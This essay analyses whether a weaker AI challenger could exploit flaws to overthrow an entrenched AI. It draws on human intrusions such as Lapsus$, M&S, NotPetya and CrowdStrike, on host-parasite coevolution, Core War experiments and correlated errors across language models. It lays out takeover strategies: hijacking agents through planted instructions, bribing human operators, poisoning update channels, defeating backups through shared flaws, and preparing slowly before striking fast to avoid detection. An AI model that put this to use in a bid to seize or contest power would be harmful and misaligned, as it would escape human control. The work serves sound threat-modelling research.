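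AI tools seem to have increased the number of attempted intrusions without changing the methods much. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in late 2026 still relied on known weaknesses.

### The attempts that nobody counts

These cases don't show how often such attacks succeed. The Cyber Safety Review Board says that some of Lapsus$'s attempts failed, but it gives no success rate. Lapsus$ had dozens of victims. If it had 50, the headlines would have looked the same whether it made 100 attempts, a success rate of 50%, or 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 5%.

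The way investigators find cases makes this worse. The Board chose organisations to approach from those that had already disclosed an attack, and some known victims declined to take part. A company that turns away a suspicious caller has little reason to announce it, so failed attacks rarely get into the record.

Some successful attacks also go unreported. Norman said M&S had reason to believe that two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. The FBI told the Board that victims sometimes hire a private firm to deal with an intrusion and never inform the authorities. The public record therefore understates how many intrusions succeed, but it probably overstates the success rate, because a blocked phone call is far easier to overlook than a break-in.

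The intruders could also choose their targets, which matters even more when comparing them with a challenger that faces a single incumbent. Lapsus$ moved quickly from one organisation to the next and polled its followers on whom to attack. Someone with a 2% chance of getting into each of 100 unrelated companies has an 87% chance of getting into at least one, while a challenger with the same chance against one incumbent has only that 2%. The record shows that weak intruders regularly beat some strong organisation, which is much easier than beating a particular one.

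### Access without lasting control

The intruders got money or data, or caused a few weeks of disruption. Twitter and M&S both regained control of their systems, and nothing in the Board's account suggests that Lapsus$ controlled any organisation's systems for long. Its extortion often failed, and the FBI had found no evidence that anyone paid the group a ransom, although other experts told the Board that some victims had.

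These intruders do not seem to have wanted lasting control, so their not gaining it doesn't show that it was out of reach. They could tweet as a former president and used this to run a bitcoin scam. The New York regulator thought someone could have used the same weakness to interfere with an election, and Norman expected a hostile state to cause very different damage from a gang seeking a ransom. The intruders' modest aims may have limited the harm as much as the defences did.

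Better-motivated intruders would still have faced owners who controlled the buildings, the machines and the staff, and so could switch systems off and start again. When M&S began restoring its systems, it banned remote working and required everyone working on them to be inside a protected data centre, where the intruders could not follow. A challenger that entered an incumbent's software would face the same problem if the incumbent, or people loyal to it, still controlled the hardware.

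Police also caught several of the intruders, some of them years later. Two members of Scattered Spider, aged 18 and 20, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to an August 2024 attack that crippled Transport for London, and were sentenced to prison the following month (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks*). One participant in the Twitter hack, who had agreed to pay $10,000 for access to an account, got five years in prison, though that sentence also covered stalking and a separate cryptocurrency theft worth about $794,000 (US Department of Justice, *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*).

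### Would an AI incumbent have the same weaknesses?

Several of these methods depend on human limits that an AI might not have. It would not approve a login request because it was tired of receiving them, and $20,000 a week would probably not tempt it. It could demand cryptographic proof of identity every time, and it could check every login on its network, which a security team of 80 people cannot do.

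But an AI can also be deceived. A much smaller model deceived GPT-OSS-120B about which player had the better hand, and GPT-Red hijacked AI agents by planting instructions in material they were reading. These attacks closely resemble a call from someone pretending to work in the IT department.

An incumbent that ran many copies of itself would also be vulnerable in a different way from M&S. Among 50,000 people, a few will be careless on any given day. Identical copies of one AI would tend to react to the same message in the same way, so adding copies would give an intruder few new chances. But a message that fooled one copy could probably fool most of the others.

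The incumbent might have human weaknesses too. It would probably need people for some time to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, and a challenger could deceive or bribe those people and their employers. If the incumbent had taken over existing companies and governments, it would also have inherited their old computer systems, and old systems were part of what made M&S hard to defend.

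An AI challenger whose attack failed would probably face a much harsher response than Lapsus$ did, though, because an incumbent that caught it would have no reason to release it. On 24 March 2022 police in London arrested seven people in connection with Lapsus$. Five days later the group announced its return and posted a screenshot of newly stolen data. Courts often release juveniles quickly, and one 18-year-old member leaked clips of an unreleased video game while on bail (Lanterman, 2023).

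## What does the coevolution of parasites and hosts add?

Viruses live off their hosts much as the intruders who broke into Twitter and M&S relied on their targets' own logins, tools and help desks. HIV has nine genes and a person has about 20,000 that code for proteins, yet HIV usually kills people who aren't treated. Someone who hopes a weak challenger could bring down a strong incumbent can therefore point to infections, where a very simple attacker often defeats a very complex defender. Biologists have also studied what happens when both sides keep adapting, which the Go experiments barely tested.

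### How so few genes can be enough

A virus needs few genes because it carries the instructions for copying itself and uses the infected cell's machinery, energy and materials to carry them out. The gene counts therefore exaggerate the mismatch between virus and host.

Computer programs can evolve to do the same. In the 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. *Evolving Parallel Computation* describes a typical run, which began with an 80-byte ancestor. Shorter programs had an advantage because they took less time to copy. Much smaller "parasites" appeared, which ran their neighbours' code in place of some of their own and so could reproduce only while they had such neighbours. Later in the run, some programs as small as 22 bytes could copy themselves without help.

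Parasites also evolve faster. A virus can go through hundreds of generations in a year, while a human generation takes two decades or more. *Reciprocal cross infection of sticklebacks with the diphyllobothriidean cestode Schistocephalus solidus* lists shorter generations, larger populations and more offspring as the usual reasons to expect parasites to stay ahead. All of these let a parasite population try far more variations than its host.

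Finally, a parasite needs to fit only one host. Many viruses must recognise a specific protein on a cell's surface to infect it, according to *Epidemiological and Evolutionary Outcomes in Gene-for-Gene and Matching Allele Models*. A virus that recognises the right protein in one species may be unable to infect any other, just as the ring adversary beat KataGo but lost to amateurs.

A challenger might share some of these advantages. It could use the incumbent's abilities by hijacking its agents, as GPT-Red did to other models, and it would have to adapt to only one opponent. But it would probably adapt more slowly than the incumbent, because it has less computing power for trying things out.

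### The Red Queen

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen named a hypothesis after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. As *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) explains the hypothesis, when one species adapts, other species counter the adaptation, so every species has to keep evolving to survive and, on average, none gets ahead.

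How such a race unfolds depends on what it takes to infect a host. Agrawal and Lively (2002), in *Infection genetics*, compare two models. In the gene-for-gene model, which comes from research on crop diseases, a host can carry resistance genes, each of which stops any parasite that lacks the corresponding "virulence" gene. A parasite with every virulence gene can therefore infect every host. In the matching-alleles model, a parasite's genes have to match the host's exactly, so each type of parasite can infect only one type of host.

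Matching between parasites and hosts produces endless cycles. The most common type of host supports the most parasites, so it suffers most and becomes rarer. Another type takes its place and the parasites that fit it spread, so a host benefits from being unusual.

In the gene-for-gene model, cycles occur only if resistance and virulence genes have side effects that lower their carriers' fitness. When parasites that can infect every host are common, resistance genes have these side effects without protecting the host, so they become rarer. With fewer resistant hosts, parasites have less use for virulence genes, and those become rarer too. Resistance then starts to work again, and the cycle repeats.

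Agrawal and Lively joined the two models with a number, *a*, that runs from 0 for pure matching to 1 for pure gene-for-gene. In their version with two genes on each side, suppose that *a* is 0.5 and that resistance and virulence genes don't themselves reduce fitness. The parasite with both virulence genes then does as well as possible on hosts with both resistance genes, half as well on hosts with one, and a quarter as well on hosts with none. Being able to infect every host now has a disadvantage, and the populations cycle as strongly as under pure matching.

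The Go exploits have features of both models. The idea of the ring attack was fairly general, since people used it to beat several strong programs. Each trained adversary was more specialized, and repairs to KataGo usually made that adversary useless until someone retrained it.

Resistance can also become too much of a burden for hosts to keep adding more. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment in which bacteria at first became more resistant to a virus while the virus became better at infecting them. As the burden of resistance grew, this escalation stopped and the two sides began to cycle through different defences and attacks. KataGo's defensive training similarly weakened its ordinary play. An incumbent that dropped a burdensome defence once the threat seemed to have passed would be open to the old attack again.

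### Parasites from the past and the future

Such a race is hard to observe in nature because the earlier opponents are usually gone. A pond in Heverlee, Belgium, preserved some of them. Eggs of the waterflea *Daphnia magna* and spores of a bacterium that infects it can lie dormant in mud for decades. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, took two cores of the pond's mud and cut them into layers, each covering two to four years. The oldest layer was up to about 39 years old.

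The team revived waterfleas and bacteria from the layers. They exposed each group of waterfleas to bacteria from its own layer, the layer below (the past) and the layer above (the future). On average, bacteria infected 65% of the waterfleas from their own time. Bacteria from the past infected 55%, presumably because the waterfleas had changed since then. Bacteria from the future infected 57%, apparently because they had adapted to later waterfleas and lost some of their ability to infect earlier ones.

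The pattern held in most layers but was not strong, and the overall effect was only just statistically significant. The effect was clear in the first core, where the team tested three samples of bacteria per layer, and absent in the second, where they tested one. An earlier study covering a single year at another site found no such effect.

Parasites from a different time than their waterflea hosts still infected them about 85% as often as parasites from the same time did, so the waterfleas' evolution had given them only partial protection. KataGo's first repair, by contrast, completely stopped the original ring adversary from winning, but a retrained one could still win.

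### When the host can't keep up

Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Running with the Red Queen*, tested what happens when only the parasite can adapt quickly. Their hosts were tiny worms, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Some could only fertilise themselves, some could reproduce only by mating, and some could do either. Mating shuffles genes from two parents, so it produces more varied offspring.

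The team kept five populations of each kind under each of three conditions: no harmful bacteria, a harmful strain that never changed, and harmful bacteria that could evolve along with the worms. To make the evolving bacteria more dangerous, the team bred each generation from those that had killed a worm within 24 hours.

All five populations of self-fertilising worms that faced evolving bacteria died out within 20 generations, after their death rate had more than tripled in the first ten. Every other population survived, including the self-fertilising worms that faced the unchanging strain. Extinction therefore required both bacteria that kept improving and worms that couldn't respond.

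Among worms that could reproduce with or without mating, the share of offspring from mating rose from 20% to more than 70% within eight generations, whether or not the bacteria were evolving. It then fell back against the unchanging strain but stayed high against the evolving bacteria. A follow-up, *Temporal dynamics of outcrossing and host mortality rates in host-pathogen experimental coevolution*, found that deaths in these populations rose for the first ten generations, while mating was still uncommon, and then fell.

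This is the best biological evidence for a challenger, because a simple attacker wiped out a more complex defender. But the experimenters selected for bacteria that killed quickly and kept supplying them with worms. In nature, bacteria that killed this fast might run out of hosts. *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* (Slowinski, Cho and colleagues, 2023) also notes that theory predicts this benefit of mating only where parasites are highly virulent, so the worms' response may not be typical.

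The self-fertilising worms also had almost no way to adapt. That makes them more like a frozen Go program than an incumbent that keeps learning, although an incumbent made of identical copies would also lack variety.

### Are parasites usually ahead?

If parasites generally evolve faster than their hosts, they should be better at infecting the local hosts they have been evolving against than hosts of the same species from elsewhere. Biologists call this local adaptation. Greischar and Koskella (2007), in *A synthesis of experimental work on parasite local adaptation*, combined 54 studies covering 57 pairs of hosts and parasites to see how often it happens.

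Parasites seem to be ahead more often than hosts, but in many cases neither is. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* says that most studies find no local adaptation on either side, and cites 30 of those 54 studies as examples. Sometimes both sides adapt, as *Local adaptation of both plant and pathogen* reports for switchgrass and a fungus that attacks it.

Speed of reproduction mattered less than the theory suggests. Greischar and Koskella found that parasites were more often locally adapted when they migrated more than their hosts did. Hoeksema and Forde (2008), in *A meta-analysis of factors affecting local adaptation between interacting species*, also looked at generation times, but in the best-designed experiments the strongest predictor of local adaptation was which side received more genes from other populations. The likely reason is that migrants bring new variants for natural selection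 to act on. Similarly, a challenger that searches more slowly might partly compensate by borrowing ideas from outside, as Pelrine did when he copied the ring attack.

Specialising also seems to help parasites. *Host range and local parasite adaptation* compared 32 experiments and found more local adaptation among parasites that infect few species than among those that infect many. Only seven of the experiments involved specialists, so the difference is uncertain.

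Local adaptation measures only how well a parasite fits nearby hosts compared with distant ones, so even a perfectly adapted parasite may do its host little harm.

### Evolving attackers on a computer

Computer scientists have used simulated parasites to improve their hosts. The computer designer Danny Hillis used simulated evolution to develop sorting networks, which put a list of numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons. The networks soon sorted most of the test lists correctly, so the tests no longer distinguished good designs from better ones. Evolution also got stuck on designs that no small change would improve.

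Hillis then let the tests evolve too. A test list did well if the networks sorted it wrongly, so the lists evolved, like parasites, to target the networks' current weaknesses. *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reports that these parasites kept the networks from getting stuck. Their attacks improved the networks, much as exploiter agents later improved AlphaStar.

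In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve attackers in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, that share one computer memory, typically of 8,000 cells. The last warrior running wins. A warrior can, for example, crash its opponent by writing an instruction into the opponent's path. The model wrote new warriors and altered old ones, and the best of each kind survived.

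The team first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of the human-written ones on average. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of them, but each was a specialist, much like the ring adversary, and beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

The 96.3% figure counts a human warrior if *any* of the evolved ones beat or tied it, including those that had evolved against a different target. If every evolved warrior had an independent 27.9% chance against every human one, ten of them would be enough to reach about 96%. Some human warriors are probably hard for all the evolved ones, so it would probably take more than ten. The figure is still weak evidence that an attacker can reliably beat the particular opponent it trained on, which is what a challenger needs to do.

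A weak model became a useful attacker through trial and error, and using larger models made no significant difference in early tests. The simulation allowed the model unlimited failures, and its targets never changed.

Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 longer contests, in which each new warrior had to beat its predecessors. Later warriors did better on average against human-written warriors they had never faced, and one beat 80% of them. The number of rock-paper-scissors loops also fell by 77% when each new warrior evolved against as many as ten predecessors instead of only the latest.

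These later warriors may still have serious flaws, because the team tested them against existing human warriors and not against new attackers evolved to beat them. Ding's Street Fighter agents failed that second kind of test. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) note in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that self-play searches for the most robust player rather than for every way to beat a given one. An incumbent would need both kinds of search.

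### Living off a host and replacing it

A challenger wants to remove the incumbent, but parasites seldom eliminate their hosts. Most depend on a living host, so a parasite that wiped out its only host species would die out too. In the Belgian pond, the bacteria produced more spores over the decades and increasingly reduced the waterfleas' ability to reproduce, yet both species were still present in the most recent layers. An intruder who steals a company's data and leaves it in business is a closer human parallel than one who takes the company over.

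Brockhurst and colleagues list several ways the relationship between a parasite and its host can end, and in none of them does the parasite replace the host. The parasite may destroy its host and die out with it, the host may evolve to get rid of the parasite, or the parasite may gradually disappear as hosts become too few or too scattered.

Collapse is most likely when a disease reaches hosts that have never encountered anything like it. The amphibian chytrid fungus is the best-known case. It probably came from East Asia, where amphibians seem to live with it, and spread around the world with the trade in live animals. The fungus infects the skin, through which frogs take in water and salts, and a severe infection can stop the heart. Biologists link it to declines in hundreds of species and probably dozens of extinctions, although other causes, such as habitat loss, make the exact numbers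 hard to establish.

The chytrid fungus can destroy a host species without dying out because it infects many others, including some that tolerate it. A challenger could also destroy the incumbent and survive if it didn't depend on the incumbent's computers or power supply. But the fungus had thousands of amphibian species to spread among, and most of them survived. A challenger with only one opponent would need that opponent to be vulnerable.

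Hosts that have faced parasites before are much harder to destroy. *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites* found that sexually produced offspring were twice as resistant as asexual ones to parasites that had evolved alongside their parents. The immune systems of people and other vertebrates also learn to recognise an infection within days, long before the species could evolve a defence. This is more like Libratus repairing its poker strategy overnight than anything KataGo did during a game.

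Parasites got past these defences through enormous numbers of attempts. In most failures they lost one virus or bacterium out of millions, whereas a single detected failure might end a challenger's campaign. A challenger could make up for some of this by planning. Unlike natural selection, an intelligent attacker can work towards an attack whose first nine steps are useless and whose tenth wins.

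The incumbent can plan too. A host species can't examine its own design, find a dangerous protein and replace it throughout the population within a week, but an AI that controlled its own software might. Evolution also tends to keep old parts in use, because each small change has to work with everything around it. KataGo's developers, by contrast, could retrain the program or change its network whenever they liked, but they did neither to fix the ring flaw until someone had shown them a game KataGo lost because of it.

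## Could one exploit decide a contest against an AI that has backups and adapts?

Capturing one ring of stones was enough to beat KataGo because Go is played on a single board and the game ends. The ring was worth more points than KataGo could win back elsewhere, and the result was final once both players passed. A contest over power may continue after a comparable loss. An incumbent AI that loses one data centre can carry on from the others, and even if it loses them all, it may still have a copy of itself in storage.

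To win, a challenger would have to get into the incumbent's systems, spread to enough of them to matter, hold them while the incumbent tries to take them back, and stop it from rebuilding from what survives. Intruders who want money or data can stop after the first step or two. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones had worked, the challenger would succeed only about 6% of the time. But a single flaw might get it through several steps at once, for example if the same flaw let it into both one copy of the incumbent and the backups.

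### When backups fail together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several backups fail at once because they share a flaw. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen credit the most widely used model of such failures to K. N. Fleming, who introduced it in 1975. The model divides a component's failures into those that happen independently and those that hit every similar component together.

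A simple version of the model fits the incumbent. Suppose it has n backups, and an attack that has beaten the main system would beat any given backup with probability p. Let b be the share of flaws that all the backups have in common. The chance of losing every backup is then roughly

bp + ((1 − b)p)^n

Here bp is the chance that a shared flaw makes all the backups fail together, and the rest of the formula is the chance that they all fail separately.

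If p is 0.5 and the incumbent has five independent backups, it loses all of them about 3% of the time. If b is 0.2, the risk rises to about 11%, and 10 percentage points of that come from shared flaws. Adding backups would hardly help, because even fifty would leave the risk at 10%. Halving b to 0.1 while keeping five backups would cut the risk to about 7%. If b is 1, the risk is 50%, the same as with a single backup.

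Engineers usually assume that b is small. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in an industrial safety standard that gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the component. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests 10% as a cautious starting value for nuclear plants. But those figures describe accidents, which happen more or less at random. A challenger that knew about the backups would look for flaws they all share, so the effective b would be higher.

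The model is also too pessimistic in assuming that a shared flaw always disables every backup. A real attack might disable only three out of five.

Rausand and Lundteigen also distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to the same cause. Coupling factors include running the same software and sharing a building, a maintenance crew or a set of procedures. An incumbent can therefore protect its backups by making them different from one another or by keeping them apart.

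### How alike are different AIs?

Copies of one AI model have identical weights, so they share any flaw in those weights, and b is close to 1. The copies may still behave differently, because their instructions and memories can differ and because language models generate text partly at random. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same model, 67% of the trials succeeded.

That randomness is weak protection against an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, a message that worked 67% of the time would fool all five copies on the first attempt only 14% of the time. With three attempts at each copy, it would fool all five 83% of the time.

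An incumbent could use different models as backups instead, but those also tend to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five gained 44% of the reliability they would have gained if they had failed independently. The figure was below 30% when one model wrote all the programs in a group.

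*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program. AI coding agents wrote 48 versions, using various models and three programming languages. At least two versions failed in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

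Even so, grouping the versions in threes and taking a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been less than one failure per group.

How often every model fails at once matters more for an incumbent that needs only one working backup. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimated that the nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones.

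Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same pattern in a much larger group. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail together on only 2.3%. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group will fail together, so an incumbent that compared its backups two at a time could badly underestimate its risk. But 17 problems is a small number, and some may have been too hard for every model rather than evidence of a shared flaw.

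*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

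However, a large enough group often includes at least one model that gets the answer right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, so it was not a reliable way to pick out the right answer. An incumbent would also struggle to tell which of its backups to trust if an attack deceived most of them without visibly damaging them.

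All these studies count ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attacks may transfer between models more or less easily than mistakes do. Jain and colleagues' attacks worked in only 12% of trials against other models, but the ring flaw turned up in every strong Go program that Wu tested. For backups built on different models, b is therefore probably well below 1, but nobody has measured it for the kind of attack a challenger would use.

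Layers of defence can also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that this is likely when one family of models writes software, defends it and tests it for weaknesses. An incumbent that gave all three jobs to copies of itself might miss the same flaw in each one.

### The race against repair

A challenger also needs time. If the incumbent detects intrusions at a constant rate of r per day and a takeover needs T days, the chance that the challenger stays unnoticed throughout is

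e^(−rT)

If r is 0.5, the incumbent takes two days on average to notice an intrusion, about as long as M&S took. A challenger would then have a 3% chance of finishing unnoticed if it needed a week, and a 61% chance if it needed a day.

Most organisations take longer to detect intruders than M&S did. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security company's own investigations, reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11. If the detection rate is constant, r is about 0.05, and an intruder would have a 70% chance of going unnoticed for a week. The true rate may be lower, because Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody eventually found. An AI that read every log on its network would probably detect intruders much faster.

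Real detection rates also change during an attack. Taking over thousands of machines is easier to detect than using one stolen account, so a challenger would do best to prepare slowly and then strike quickly. Mandiant reports that intruders currently specialise in one or the other. Spies try to stay hidden for as long as possible, while criminals seek immediate damage and try to prevent recovery. Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) adds that ransomware gangs increasingly attack backups and the systems that control who can log in, which victims need in order to recover.

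Criminals have also become faster at passing on access. According to Security Point Break, the median time between a break-in and a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

After noticing an attack, the incumbent still has to find the flaw and fix it before the attack succeeds. Libratus did this overnight between poker sessions, which would be fast enough to stop a takeover that needed a week but not one that needed an hour.

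### Maersk, June 2017

The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers in a single attack. According to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), hackers linked to Russian military intelligence broke into a Ukrainian software company and hid destructive code, now known as NotPetya, in updates to its tax software, which about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used. Maersk had the software on a computer in Odessa, and NotPetya spread from there through Maersk's global network, which had few internal barriers.

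NotPetya crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Maersk's staff needed about two hours to disconnect everything. Even an incumbent that noticed intrusions within an hour would have been too late to prevent the damage.

Maersk had backups of most of its individual servers, but not of the roughly 150 domain controllers that determined which users could reach which systems. The controllers kept copies of one another's data, and Maersk relied on the working ones to restore any that failed. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

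If each controller had faced a 95% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing all 150 would have been about 0.05%. But they were on the same network, so having 150 of them gave little more protection than having one.

The Ghanaian office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and a colleague flew it to Britain. Maersk used that one copy to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, although full recovery took nearly two months. Steinberg and colleagues report that as many as 600 people from Maersk and the consulting firm Deloitte worked on the rebuilding at once. Meanwhile, port staff kept paper records and took orders by WhatsApp.

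The surviving controller was saved by being out of reach, so it did not need to be different from the others. An incumbent could easily get the same protection by keeping a few copies of itself offline. But an offline copy can't restart itself, so the incumbent would need people or machines that the attack hadn't reached to switch it on. The copy would also have the flaw that the challenger had just exploited, so reconnecting it without fixing that flaw might mean losing it too.

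NotPetya got into Maersk's network and spread without much difficulty, but Maersk was not its main target, and nobody tried to stop the company from rebuilding. Maersk recovered with the help of a machine in Ghana that had been offline during the attack. To prevent that kind of recovery, a challenger would have to find the surviving machine or attack it when someone switched it back on.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

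In July 2024, an accident disabled far more machines than NotPetya had at Maersk. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. That is an average of about 109,000 devices for each minute the update was available.

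The flaw had been in CrowdStrike's software since February. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the program expected 21 inputs while another supplied only 20. Until July, every test and update had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The July update made the program read it, and Windows crashed. KataGo's ring flaw stayed hidden for a similar reason, because ordinary games hardly ever triggered it.

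Both kinds of protection worked. Mac and Linux computers escaped because they were different enough, and some Windows machines escaped because they happened to be offline during those 78 minutes. But withdrawing the update didn't restore the machines that had already crashed. Staff had to apply the fix to each computer by hand unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of machines were back online.

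If the incumbent updated all its copies through one such system, a challenger that took control of it could reach them all without breaking into each one. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these updates in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines before it reaches the rest. Staged releases would also stop a crude attack, but perhaps not a malicious update that behaved normally until every copy had installed it.

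### What would favour each side?

The two formulas show how much the outcome depends on the incumbent's preparation. The table assumes that the challenger has already got in, that p is 0.5, that detection always stops the attack, and that going unnoticed and beating the backups are independent.

| Incumbent and attack | Chance of staying unnoticed | Chance of beating every backup | Chance of both |
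|---|---|---|---|
| Identical backups, r = 0.05, takeover needs a week | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Five backups with b = 0.2, r = 0.5, takeover needs a week | 3% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Five backups with b = 0.2, r = 0.5, takeover needs an hour | 98% | 11% | 11% |

The careful incumbent is about a hundred times safer than the careless one against a slow attack. A fast attack removes most of that advantage because good detection is then almost useless, so the incumbent has to rely on its backups. These percentages depend on the assumed inputs, but they show why an incumbent would want offline copies even if it trusted its ability to detect intruders.

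An incumbent that knew about the Maersk case could arrange all of this. It might still hesitate to use different models as backups, because a model different enough to survive the attack might also have different goals. Such a backup would need enough power to take over the incumbent's work after a disaster, which would make it a possible challenger. An incumbent that feared this might prefer identical copies under central control, but a single exploit does the most damage to that arrangement. Offline copies of itself avoid the trust problem, though they become outdated and keep its old flaws.

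If some part of the incumbent survived the first strike and repaired the flaw, a challenger with only one exploit would have to find another before it could attack again.

### The incumbent can search for exploits too

The incumbent could also attack the challenger, which has flaws of its own, as the ring adversary did. The incumbent would probably have far more computing power to search for them, and the challenger would have fewer backups. If the challenger had only one, an attack that had already beaten its main system would also beat the backup half the time, at the same p of 0.5. An incumbent with five partly different backups would lose all of them to such an attack 11% of the time.

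Using an exploit can also give it to the other side. EternalBlue, one of the tools inside NotPetya, came from the US National Security Agency. Steinberg and colleagues explain that the agency had found a flaw in Windows and kept it secret for five years. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool in April 2017. The WannaCry worm used it in May, and NotPetya in June. NotPetya then spread beyond its intended victims and hit two Russian state companies, Rosneft and Gazprom.

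If the challenger shared the flaw it exploited, any surviving part of the incumbent that had a record of the attack could try it on the challenger. The challenger would know about the flaw first, so it could try to repair itself before attacking. But the Go experiments suggest that such a repair might stop that exact attack and leave similar ones open.

The incumbent's main difficulty is that it can't practise against a challenger it doesn't know about. Until the first strike, it would have to practise on stand-ins, such as other AIs built by similar methods, and the exploits it found might transfer to the challenger as poorly as the ring adversary did to other systems. Once it captured a copy of the challenger, it could practise as much as it liked.

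## How far does the evidence carry over to a challenger facing an entrenched AI?

Anyone who draws hope from the known exploits has to get from board games, help desks and bacteria to a contest over power. The argument for hope runs roughly like this:

1. Some very strong systems have had cheap, decisive flaws.
2. Greater capability did not remove those flaws.
3. An AI strong enough to hold power therefore probably has some too.
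4. A weaker AI could find one and use it to displace the incumbent.

The opposing argument is that the Go results are sound but don't carry over. KataGo couldn't detect that it was being tricked, work out how, or repair itself before the next game. An entrenched AI might do all three. It would also control who could study it, and it could destroy any challenger it caught trying.

### Did flaws shrink as systems got stronger?

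The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained shows that a very strong system can have a decisive flaw. It is more doubtful that a challenger could find such a flaw with little compute, since the Go attacks that held up against deep search took a substantial fraction of the compute used to train KataGo.

Even within Go, the evidence is mixed on whether stronger programs are harder to mislead. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) tested whether adding meaningless moves to a position could mislead four Go programs. KataGo was by far the hardest to trick into a bad move, followed by Leela Zero, then ELF OpenGo and CGI at about the same level, an order that matches how well they play. But when the attack aimed to make a program misjudge who was winning, KataGo was only the third hardest to fool, behind Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The ring attack relies on this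 second kind of error, against which KataGo's extra strength may have helped least.

Making image classifiers (programs that label photographs) harder to fool can make them less accurate on ordinary photographs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR AI, reviews the evidence. A classifier with one of the best defences labelled 74% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 43% of photographs that an attacker had altered slightly. Another defended classifier scored 84% on ordinary photographs, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. The essay also notes that greater capability often helps. For example, classifiers that first train on a large general collection of images are harder to fool.

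The Go programs may have been too small. When the Go results came out, one reader made a rough calculation from a theory about how large a network must be to behave smoothly. It suggested that Go programs, with about 100 million parameters, might need a thousand times as many to lose most of their flaws. This was speculation, and language models of that size still have many flaws, although their task is much harder than Go. If the theory is right, an incumbent could avoid many exploits by using a bigger network.

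### Chess, where the exploits faded

Chess players once had many tricks for beating programs that calculated far better than they did. Programs of the 1990s and early 2000s searched a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the position by rough rules, such as counting pieces. If a program searched ten moves ahead, it did nothing to stop a plan that took fifteen to work. Players therefore kept the position closed, avoided tactical fights and built up an advantage slowly.

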